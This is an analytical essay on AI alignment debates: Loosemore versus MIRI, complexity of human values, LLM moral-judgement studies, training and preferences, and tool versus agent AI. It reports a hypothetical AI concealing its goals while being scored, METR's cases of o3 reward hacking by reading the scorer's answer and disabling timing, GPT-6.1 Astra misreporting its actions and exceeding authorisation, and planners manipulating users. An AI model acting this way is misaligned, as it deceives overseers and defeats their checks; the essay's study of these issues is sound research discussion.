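Yudkowsky and Bensinger did hold a weaker view, that machines would understand language only when it was nearly too late to use that ability. In 2010 Yudkowsky quoted someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and wrote "Well said." If that were true, people designing the goals of a dangerous machine could not first consult a harmless one that understood ordinary speech well. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language models to become so capable so early.

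### Loosemore's objection

MIRI often warned of machines that would do something grotesque while following their instructions. Muehlhauser wrote that a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness might rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that this scenario was incoherent. He wrote that most people would doubt the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed such a plan, and he saw no reason to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

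Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, had objected in 2006 to a similar example of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI learns from pictures that smiling faces are good and fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He said that such an AI would have to be clever enough to take control of the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Loosemore's main argument was that a superintelligent machine would contradict itself if it ignored its programmers' protests about the jars. It would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. The protests would be strong evidence of a fault. To carry on regardless, the machine would have to treat its own conclusion as beyond error, an assumption that Loosemore called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He expected the machine to notice the contradiction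 and redesign itself to be safe.

Defenders of MIRI replied by separating beliefs from goals. One of them wrote in the thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* that the machine will understand that its programmers did not want what it is doing and now regard its goal as a mistake. It won't care, because nobody programmed it to want what they want. Such a machine can readily accept that its beliefs may be wrong and still have no reason to change its goal, just as a burglar can learn that the householder objects without finding an error in his plan.

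Loosemore was not persuaded, and reported in the same discussion that Steve Omohundro, whose paper on the basic drives of AI systems was one of those Loosemore was criticizing, had accepted without hesitation that the doctrine was implicit in the kind of AI they were all discussing. Even so, the reply seems logically right, because the protest would show the machine an error only if its goal already referred to what the programmers meant.

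Loosemore proposed making the goal include a check of each plan against the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would rewire their brains without asking them first. This is a fair question if the check comes before every action. But the proposal then depends on somebody having written the check correctly, which is the specification problem again.

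Loosemore's criticism of the assumed design has lasted better. The scenarios assume that a machine stores its goal as an explicit statement, separate from what it learns about the world. He contrasted this with what he called swarm relaxation, in which many small units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals would arise the same way thoughts do, with a lot of context, so there would be no single statement to misread. He counted about seven billion working examples of this design, all of them people, and no human-level examples of the logical kind. This is good reason to doubt that literal-minded machines are inevitable but little reason to expect obedient ones, since people use contraception even though evolution selected them for reproducing.

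Critics of *The Maverick Nanny* also replied that the jars and the smileys were only illustrations, and that ruling them out would leave many other ways to fail. Loosemore thought his critics then had to name a failure that a machine wouldn't catch even if it took all the context into account.

### The argument from complexity

The orthogonality thesis allows for an intelligent machine with a bad goal but does not make one likely. Yudkowsky made this point himself in *Complexity of value*, where he said that building a benevolent AI might not be especially difficult if the right goal were barely harder to write down than "make diamonds". His argument therefore also needed the premise that human values have high algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print "ab" a thousand times, but most strings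 of random letters need a program about as long as the string itself.

Yudkowsky argued that human values are both complex and fragile. They consist of many independent facts, and no simple principle summarises them. The philosopher William Frankena's list of values, which includes life, knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom and adventure, suggests this complexity. Values are fragile in that a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. The missing bytes might, for instance, be the ones that require someone conscious to be there to enjoy the result.

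In the long discussion under Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, a commenter set out the whole argument in numbered steps, which come to roughly this:

1. People fail when they try to write down by hand what they want, so what they want must be complex.
2. An AI gets its goals from some process, which makes certain goals more likely than others.
3. Nobody knows how to steer that process towards a particular goal.
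4. Without steering, the process favours simple goals, so any particular complex goal is very unlikely.
5. An AI is therefore unlikely to have human values.

A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so a goal that takes N bits to state is one of 2^N strings of the same length. For N = 100, the chance of hitting the right string by luck is

1 / 2^100 ≈ 7.9 × 10^−31,

or about 8 in 10^31. A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters, whereas Yudkowsky's 1,000 bytes are 8,000 bits. The sum also flatters the odds, because it ignores all the shorter goals that a process with a taste for simplicity would favour.

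The argument appears to depend on the complexity of the values, but another commenter objected that the conclusion follows for fairly simple values too. With N = 20, the chance is only one in a million. If nobody can steer the process at all, nobody can build a reliable diamond-maker either. Fragility makes surprisingly little difference, since the chance rises only to about 8 in 10^28 if ten of the hundred bits turn out not to matter.

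Steering greatly improves the odds. If designers can set s of the N bits correctly and leave the rest to luck, the chance of getting all N right rises from 1 / 2^N to 1 / 2^(N − s).

| Bits in the goal | Bits the designers can set | Chance of getting the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | about 1 in a million |
| 100 | none | about 8 in 10^31 |
| 100 | 30 | about 8 in 10^22 |
| 20 | 30 | certain |
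| 100 | 97 | 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 100 | certain |

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that nobody knows how to steer an AI. Complexity matters only if designers have enough control to specify a simple goal but too little to specify a complex one. A long description is not much of an obstacle by itself. The rule for recognising cats must take far more than a hundred bits to describe, yet networks learn it from labelled pictures, since a million yes-or-no labels can carry up to a million bits.

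The commenter contrasted this argument with another, which holds that complex values are hard to aim at because they are complex. One objection to that other argument is that a short instruction can refer to something long. If people had a function that scored outcomes reliably, "maximise what this function returns" would be a short instruction however long the function was. Yudkowsky had similarly acknowledged that a short program might in principle pick out human values by re-running evolution repeatedly until a species like ours appeared. He excluded this method because it would need absurd computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. He meant his thesis to cover only methods that people could acceptably use.

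A short label for human values, or even a perfect specification of them, would not make a machine care about them. In an analogy from a further comment in the thread, a scientist wants cow cells that will grow into meat in a vat, which requires getting about 500 gene variants right. A colleague gives her a formula for choosing the variants. She now knows exactly what she wants, but she has no tool for getting it into the cells.

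Yudkowsky had a better reason than counting bits to doubt that people could steer AI. He argued that learning facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and spot enemies, and the same brains later worked out general relativity. He thought that values have no such core, so a machine that learns to do right on several kinds of moral problem may do wrong on the next kind. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in terms of sets. The values people can communicate are only a subset of the values they have, and a machine that matches that subset perfectly may differ anywhere outside it.

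But what people would approve of is a matter of fact, so by Yudkowsky's argument a machine's understanding of human values should keep improving as it gets better at facts in general, even if its own goals do not come to match those values. The 2025 paper, however, treats the messiness of values as an obstacle to predicting people's judgements as well.

By 2016 Yudkowsky had concluded that if an AI gave correct moral answers nobody had taught it, it was much more likely to have learned to say whatever makes programmers trust it than to have found a simple core of morality. He may have been right, but anyone who accepts this has decided in advance to treat good answers as very weak evidence of good goals, and needs to say what stronger evidence would look like.

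## What language models settled about human values

Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers have often compared language models' moral judgements with people's. These comparisons are a good test of whether an AI can understand human values, but a much poorer test of whether anyone can specify those values for an AI or whether the AI would care about them.

### Predicting what people approve of

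The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral problems in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took twenty dilemmas that the column had printed since GPT-4's release, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on Appiah's answers. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a style guide and asked for its advice. The 187 judges, who did not know the source of the advice, included laypeople, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy. Judges who rated single pieces of advice found the two sources about equally useful. Those who chose between two answers to the same dilemma picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The expert panel picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, though with so few experts this could easily be chance.

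The judges were probably not just deferring to a machine. In a follow-up with 642 people, 72.6 per cent of those who had read no advice wanted to hear from a human expert, but only 46.3 per cent of those who read both answers without labels preferred the human one.

Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that people rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly above the Ethicist's. Meincke and colleagues object that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the Ethicist's columns, and that the raters had no special knowledge of ethics. Good prose may also explain part of such results, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about a 2024 study in which people preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of undergraduates. Still, writing advice that people approve of is close to a direct test of understanding their values, and GPT-4 passed that test in the autumn of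 2023.

Language models at first appeared to agree even more closely with ordinary people's ratings. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of .95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model was reacting to familiar wording. They altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of thirty scenarios to change the meaning greatly. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models rated both.

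| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |

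The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99 on the original scenarios, but at only .46 to .64 on the altered ones. Rewording the scenarios changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42.

The high correlations never meant much, because the original scenarios are all plainly good or plainly bad. Going by the averages that Schröder and colleagues list, a program that only sorted the scenarios correctly into those two groups would correlate with people's judgments at about .99. The low correlations are more damaging, because the models missed a distinction that any adult would catch. But all four models were weak by the standards of 2026, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models less often make the related mistake of confusing opposites such as "good" and "bad".

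### Unstable and unpopular verdicts

A model might predict people well on average and still have no settled view of its own. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models favoured doing nothing even more than people do. Their answers, unlike people's, also depended on whether the question called for a yes or a no. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answer.

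Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty dilemmas to ten leading models in about 1.35 million trials and separated each model's opinion from the pull of the question's form. Suppose a model is asked whether it approves of breaking a rule to save several lives, and says yes 90 per cent of the time. Asked whether it opposes the same act, it says yes 60 per cent of the time, so on this wording it supports the act only 40 per cent of the time. The opinion and the bias are then

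opinion = 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3

bias = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

Both run from −1 to 1, and a consistent model would have a bias of 0. This one mildly favours the act and strongly favours the word "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off had a bias of −0.91, so it almost always said "no", whichever way the question was phrased, although Huang cautions that some of the data behind that figure were incomplete. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly free of bias at −0.08, but further tests with neutral labels showed a strong preference for affirmative verdicts, however they were worded (0.42 on the same scale). Every model had at least one bias of this kind.

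Huang also asked for ratings on a numerical scale, using 24 versions of the question. The ratings agreed fairly well across versions, with a typical spread of about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also correlated at .87 with the decisions the models stated in free text. The models did have fairly stable opinions, but yes-or-no questions were a bad way to find them.

The evidence from everyday quarrels is less clear. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits changed the verdict 7.5 per cent of the time, about as often as a model changed its verdict with no edit. Retelling the story from another point of view changed it 24.3 per cent of the time. How the instructions were given had the largest effect. When they asked for the explanation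 before the verdict, or were in a separate message, the verdicts matched only 67.6 per cent of the time. Most changes came in ambiguous cases.

Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found that irrelevant emotional pictures and stories could shift models' moral judgements by over 30 per cent, even in clear cases. People's judgements are not perfectly steady either. The paper cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls affected them.

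Some models also reach consistent verdicts that many people would reject. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one. In the footbridge version, saving them requires pushing a man into its path. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put each case 1,000 times to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5 per cent of the time and never recommended the push, while o1-mini recommended the lever 99.2 per cent of the time and the push 40.1 per cent. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested choices about who to spare in self-driving car crashes. For most GPT-4o models, being a pedestrian instead of a passenger raised a person's chance of being spared by more than 0.5, compared with 0.1 when people made the choices.

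*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) even found that larger and more capable models differed more from a representative sample of Americans. But a model can understand people better without agreeing with them more, and these studies mostly asked models for their own verdicts. A developer can train a model to be unusually cautious, or to decide by the number of lives saved, without making it any worse at predicting what the public thinks. The paper suggests that this kind of training explains the differences, because they cluster by company, but its evidence can't confirm that explanation.

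The dispute over understanding ended mostly because of evidence. Yudkowsky and Bensinger's view was that machines would master ordinary language only very late, which would have made GPT-4 a surprise. Misreading a sentence about a mosquito is a real fault, but later events have given little reason to think such faults are permanent.

### Whether a good rating is a specification

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett argued that GPT-4 had also made specification look easier. He pointed out that it could explicitly judge outcomes as good or bad almost as well as an average person, and that it usually followed instructions as people meant them. He did not claim that it cared about human values. He wrote that people could soon describe an outcome to a later model, ask how good it was, and use the reply as a value function.

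Under Barnett's proposal, the man using Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump to save his mother could connect the Pump to a language model that reads a description of each possible outcome and scores it. He would not need the photograph. The model would give a low score to an outcome in which his mother's body flies out of an exploding building, even though he never thought to mention explosions.

The claim depends on how good the function has to be, and Barnett's standard was ordinary human judgement. He argued that Yudkowsky had used the same standard, since the 2007 story concerns the judgements that the person making the wish would make. Yudkowsky had also later written that by alignment he meant getting a powerful AI not to kill everyone, rather than giving it perfect goals or even good answers to dilemmas on which sensible people disagree. Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell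 good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. He thought the complexity of human values showed only that a machine has to learn them, since nobody can write them all down.

Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected specification to be hard partly because it expected AI to become good at language so late. Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had changed some of their views about AI because it reached GPT-4's level of language ability earlier than they expected, before it could match people in general science.

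One objection is that a rating can be accurate on ordinary outcomes and still fail when a powerful system searches for the highest score. Suppose that one plan in a million is a disaster to which the rater mistakenly gives a perfect score, above any good plan. A system that considers 100 plans comes across such a disaster with probability

1 − 0.999999^100 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one chance in 10,000. If it considers ten million plans, the probability is

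1 − 0.999999^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995.

It then chooses the disaster, because that has the highest score. The rater is equally good in both cases, and would do very well in any test of a few thousand examples. MIRI's writers discussed a problem of this kind under the name "edge instantiation", and Barnett lists it among the difficulties they foresaw.

The studies of unstable verdicts suggest where a search might find such mistakes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got different verdicts on the same quarrel by changing who told the story. They could also make models blame the narrator more by adding a line in which other people blamed the narrator. A system that wrote its own descriptions of outcomes could keep rewriting them until one scored well.

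An average person would also eventually approve a terrible plan if someone showed them ten million plans and kept the one they liked best. Barnett may therefore be right that GPT-4 came close to human judgement, but the objection that human judgement is not enough may also be correct. This matters more when the system searches harder for a highly rated plan. A model that writes a single plan for rating does little to exploit the rater's errors, whereas reinforcement learning can make millions of attempts and reward whatever scores highest.

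The other objection is that nobody knows how to make a system pursue the rating. Soares had written that most of the alignment problem lay in directing a powerful mind at any target at all, and that choosing the target was the smaller part. Barnett agreed that his argument did not solve this. His claim was only about obtaining the function, so the objection is a poor answer to it, but a good reason not to take much comfort from it. People also disagree about whether MIRI had always put the emphasis there.

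The dispute over specification ended partly because evidence made listing human values by hand look obsolete, and partly because people came to treat the pointing problem as the real one and stopped arguing about the function. The second reason is less sound, because the original question included whether a learned rating can withstand strong optimisation, and GPT-4's good answers provide very little evidence about that.

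### Whether training corrects preferences

Bensinger argued that an AI would come to understand human values more easily than it would come to care about them. Reality "bites back", as he put it, when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A flaw in reasoning that spoils a machine's biochemistry will probably spoil its economics too, so the pressure to be competent corrects many errors at once. But a machine that cares less about human welfare need not be any worse at predicting the movements of the planets. The complexity of human values makes it harder still to get an AI to care about them, because general intelligence does not supply the missing pieces.

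His example was an AI whose makers want it to fill the universe with diamond. Suppose that training accidentally leaves it wanting to calculate digits of pi. It works out that its makers want diamonds, and that making diamonds for now is the best way to get what it wants. It then behaves like an AI that does want diamonds, so training does not penalize it. Bensinger added that having half of human values does not lead a system to acquire the other half, whereas a system with half of the abilities it needs has good reason to acquire the rest.

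One critic replied that training corrects whatever its designers choose to score. If half of the examples reward good conduct, a model is penalised as much for getting values wrong as for getting facts wrong. As the model improves, the feedback also corrects subtler mistakes. A model that has learned never to lie, for example, will be marked down for telling Nazis who is hiding in the attic, and so learn the exception. On this view, partly learned values do move towards complete ones, because trainers keep correcting the model.

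The critic is right that training as such doesn't favour facts over values, but training scores behaviour, and a machine whose goal is to produce digits of pi behaves perfectly while anyone is scoring it. Bensinger also pointed out that nobody could give an AI a low score for destroying the world, because nobody would be left to do it. Facts are also easier to score in practice. When a model predicts the next word of a text, the text supplies the right answer, whereas somebody has to judge whether conduct was good, and a model can learn to fool the judge.

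None of this shows that training produces machines like the one in Bensinger's story. His example requires a system with a definite goal of its own and enough foresight to conceal it. A badly trained model might only have bad habits, which further training could replace.

### Cheating that the model could recognise

The best-known experimental evidence on whether language models care about human values concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The report deals mainly with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

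In one task, o3 had to write a program to perform a calculation quickly. The scoring system computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled the step that let the scorer time the calculation properly, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. When METR then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

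The old boat-racing program had no concept of a race, so it could not have understood what its designers wanted and ignored it. METR's researchers thought o3 often did understand what its designers wanted. On another task, they told o3 it was helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and it still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. Telling it to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference.

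The 14 in 20 are runs in which o3 described a plan to cheat in its first response, and with only twenty runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. The story about the scientists was contrived enough that o3 may well have realised nothing was at stake. METR also acknowledges that models may treat its tests as a game in which exploiting loopholes is allowed. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploit was what the user wanted. People who attempted METR's tasks almost never cheated in the same way, even with money at stake, but they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

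Cheating was also rare on most tasks. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of mainly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, where o3 cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, although the tasks were also harder. METR thinks its counts are probably too low, because its methods for spotting cheating missed some cases.

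On these tasks, o3 did not act on the user's intention, even when it could recognise that a plan went against it. This is fairly strong evidence against the hope that a model that understands people's intentions will also care about them. It is much weaker evidence for Bensinger's view of a machine with hidden goals, because o3 usually described its cheating openly, and a habit learned from earlier rewards would explain the behaviour just as well.

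METR's explanation partly supports both sides. Its tasks probably resemble the reinforcement learning exercises that reward models for high scores more than the exercises that train them to respect users. More training in respecting users, in more varied settings, might be enough to stop the cheating. But punishing every cheat a monitor catches could teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR would prefer that developers use the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then fix them.

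### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers still had the problem fifteen months later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release in late September after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

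The new model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to train a model both to push through obstacles and to stay within its limits. OpenAI evidently changed the model's conduct, which fits the critic's view that training shapes conduct as well as knowledge. The change also shows how a model can improve by one measure while getting worse by another that people care about more.

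OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is mildly reassuring about its testing, because the company found the fault before the public did. It is discouraging about whether models care what users want, because a newer and more capable model was worse than its predecessor at respecting what users had authorised, and a lack of understanding is unlikely to explain this. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes an earlier OpenAI report in which the company said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. By then OpenAI was also dealing with agents that had broken into outside systems.

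The dispute over caring is therefore still open, and OpenAI's next step may not settle it. The company plans to look for the cause, keep the same underlying model, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, as Bensinger's critic would recommend. If the next version passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it may have learned to respect its limits, or it may only have learned which lapses the tests detect. A pass will be strong evidence that the model cares only if a model that did not care would probably have failed, so the tests need to include chances to cheat when the model has no reason to think anyone is watching.

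## Tool, oracle and agent: the argument over AI that only advises

If nobody can be sure that a machine is aligned with human values, people could limit it to giving advice and take every action themselves. Karnofsky made the best-known case for this in 2011 and 2012. His opponents often answered as if he had proposed an oracle, an older idea that differs from his in ways that affect the argument.

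### Three kinds of system

A tool AI works out and reports what could be done but takes no action itself. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions over many steps towards a goal. An oracle AI can only answer questions, but it may have goals of its own.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a part of his critique that a LessWrong user reprinted, describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely effects and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries out the action. Some software, such as IBM's Watson, can do either. Watson played the quiz show Jeopardy! as an agent, but it can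 also just list its top answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky had seen oracles described either as hostile AIs that people lock up and force to answer, or as AIs with a carefully designed utility function that makes them want to answer helpfully. He said a tool has no wants, so there is nothing to lock up. A commenter under Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) said this matters because an oracle has a lasting interest in answering questions well, which may give it a reason to influence things beyond the question in front of it, for instance by steering people towards easy questions. A tool only looks for the plans that score best on the present question.

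The definitions work well for simple cases. A self-driving car has a narrow goal and may contain the same route planner as a phone, but it is an agent because it also steers.

The route planner is a less obvious case once millions of people use it. The independent researcher Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that drivers change the traffic by following the directions. Sending each driver on their own quickest route can even make everyone slower, an effect called Braess's paradox. The planner is still a tool, but its advice has large effects that no single driver chose.

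A system that writes code for a person to run is harder to classify. Formally it is a tool, because the person runs the code. But someone who cannot follow the code, or does not read it, is hardly making a decision by running it, and the code may itself be an agent. The definitions classify systems by who acts, which is a poor guide to how much that person understands.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

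Karnofsky's argument goes roughly like this:

1. To act intelligently, a program has to consider several actions and score them before it performs one.
2. If programmers can separate the scoring from the performing, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report.
3. Nearly all existing software allows this, and most of it already runs as a tool.
4. People should therefore expect advanced AI to be a tool as well, unless someone shows why it must be different.
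5. A tool has no goal that it could serve by deceiving its user, and people can examine each suggestion before acting on it, so it is far safer than an agent.

Steps 1 and 2 support the claim that tool AI is possible, steps 3 and 4 the claim that it is the likely default, and step 5 the claim that it is safer. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a safe design may lose out to a more profitable one. Karnofsky said step 1 was an intuition he was not highly confident in.

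He also asked MIRI which ways of building AI would let someone design a utility function by hand, but not let them replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. He granted that some methods, such as copying and enhancing a human brain without understanding it, might rule out building a tool. But those methods would mostly rule out MIRI's approach too.

People had given Karnofsky three reasons to expect agents anyway. The first was that AI would become powerful by rewriting its own code. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. The second was that a planner would have to act in order to collect data. He said it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. The third was that people racing for power would choose agents. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore MIRI's safety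 theories, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. This last reply was a fair criticism of MIRI's plans, but it doesn't show that people would stick to tools.

Karnofsky made firmer forecasts in his 2011 emails with Tallinn. If general AI arrived suddenly, he thought, it would almost certainly be a tool, and people would not connect it to anything that could act until they were very confident that this was safe. Tallinn put the chance of Karnofsky's whole scenario below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent, because so many things had to go right together.

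Tallinn also argued that a tool is only a few lines of code away from being an agent. Someone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best next step and then takes it. He imagined one that asks which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension would probably be easy, and that a tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands because it would help its user to get anything, including superweapons. He considered it safe in the hands of a well-meaning user whose actions other people could check. His safety claim is therefore considerably narrower than step 5 suggests. It means that the tool would not act against its user, though other people's safety would still depend on who the user was.

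### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012, disputing the forecast by pointing to software that people rarely notice. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He argued that the programs people see are the ones that make suggestions, so it is easy to overestimate how common they are. He also pointed out, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* notes, that few leading thinkers on general AI had proposed tools as the solution.

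His main reply concerned safety. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code, with one function to work out what the user wants, another to predict the result of every possible action, and a third to report the best. No real planner can try every action, so it has to take shortcuts, and these affect which plans it finds. Reporting is also difficult. The full explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions.

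So somebody has to define a good explanation, and Yudkowsky argued that the obvious definitions go wrong. If the program chooses explanations that give the user accurate beliefs, it might tell a sick man that he will certainly die soon, and be right because the prediction makes him give up on treatment. A program that instead chooses explanations that lead to good results has a reason to tell useful lies. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe planner would require much the same skills as building a safe agent, and nearly the same team.

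Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, had made a similar argument in more detail a month earlier. If a planner asked to prevent human suffering came up with a plan to kill all humans, it would tell people to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician and type a long series of commands, without stating the result. People would have to judge the plan by its summary. If a good summary is defined as one that people will later agree was good, a plan that alters their minds to make them agree scores very well. He thought a rule for good summaries was about as hard to write as the Friendly utility function it had replaced.

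He also argued that a plan achieves nothing unless people carry it out, so the planner will favour plans they find irresistible. Whether this follows depends on how the planner scores a plan. Say a town wants to reduce flooding. A plain sea wall would be worth 10 if the town built it, but the council would accept it with a probability of only 0.5. A weaker wall with a marina attached would be worth 7, and the council would accept it with probability 0.9. Scored by how well each would work if built, the plain wall wins by 10 to 7. Scored by the expected result of showing each plan to the council, the values are

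plain wall: 0.5 × 10 = 5

wall with marina: 0.9 × 7 = 6.3,

and the planner recommends the marina. A marina is harmless, but a very capable planner that scores millions of plans this way is searching for whatever persuades people. Karnofsky's wording, in which the tool calculates the best action, is closer to the scoring that ignores persuasion. A commenter on his text had noticed that the prediction function could work either way.

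Scoring plans as if people will follow them therefore removes much of the pressure to manipulate. It also makes the advice less useful, because the planner will recommend plans that people would abandon halfway. It doesn't constrain the summary, which still needs a rule.

Yudkowsky and Armstrong made a strong case that a tool needs much of the same specification work as an agent, but they did not show that it is as dangerous. Armstrong himself thought tools slightly safer. An agent could begin carrying out a plan to kill people one after another, but people following a tool's plan to do the same would presumably become suspicious after the second murder.

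Karnofsky replied that programmers have often built clear displays for software that works nothing like a human mind, such as Google Maps. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it gave a particular answer. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of seeing this, but he called that an intuition.

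### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argued that agents would beat tools even if tools worked as Karnofsky hoped. Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a share h of the total time, and a machine makes the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

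If human approval accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the machine's half by a factor of 100 makes the whole system only about 1.98 times faster, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 1.98. Even an infinitely fast machine would only double the speed, so a firm that wants to go faster than that has to remove the person.

People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, opponents' computers were increasingly winning by exploiting the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that buyers mostly want the result, not advice about it, just as someone who asks for directions wants to arrive. He accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may delay the shift to agents.

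The economic argument for removing human review is strong for fast, repetitive work and weak elsewhere. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, cutting a week of review saves about 0.2 per cent of the time.

Gwern also argues that acting makes AI more intelligent. He offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice and do as well as the tool, and it can do better where acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. The proof is also only about ability, and an agent that could limit itself to advice may not do so.

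A system that chooses its own data can learn from fewer tests. Suppose a chemical becomes harmful somewhere on a scale of 1,024 doses. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs only ten tests to find the harmful level, because 2^10 = 1,024. A list of tests fixed in advance would have to include almost every dose.

But most of Gwern's examples of useful actions happen inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, and which examples to train on. A program can do all of this and still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It can also recommend the next dose to test and wait for a person to run the test, which takes longer but saves just as many tests. The argument from learning therefore supports agents most strongly where learning requires many quick interactions with the world,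 and in those cases it is largely the argument from speed.

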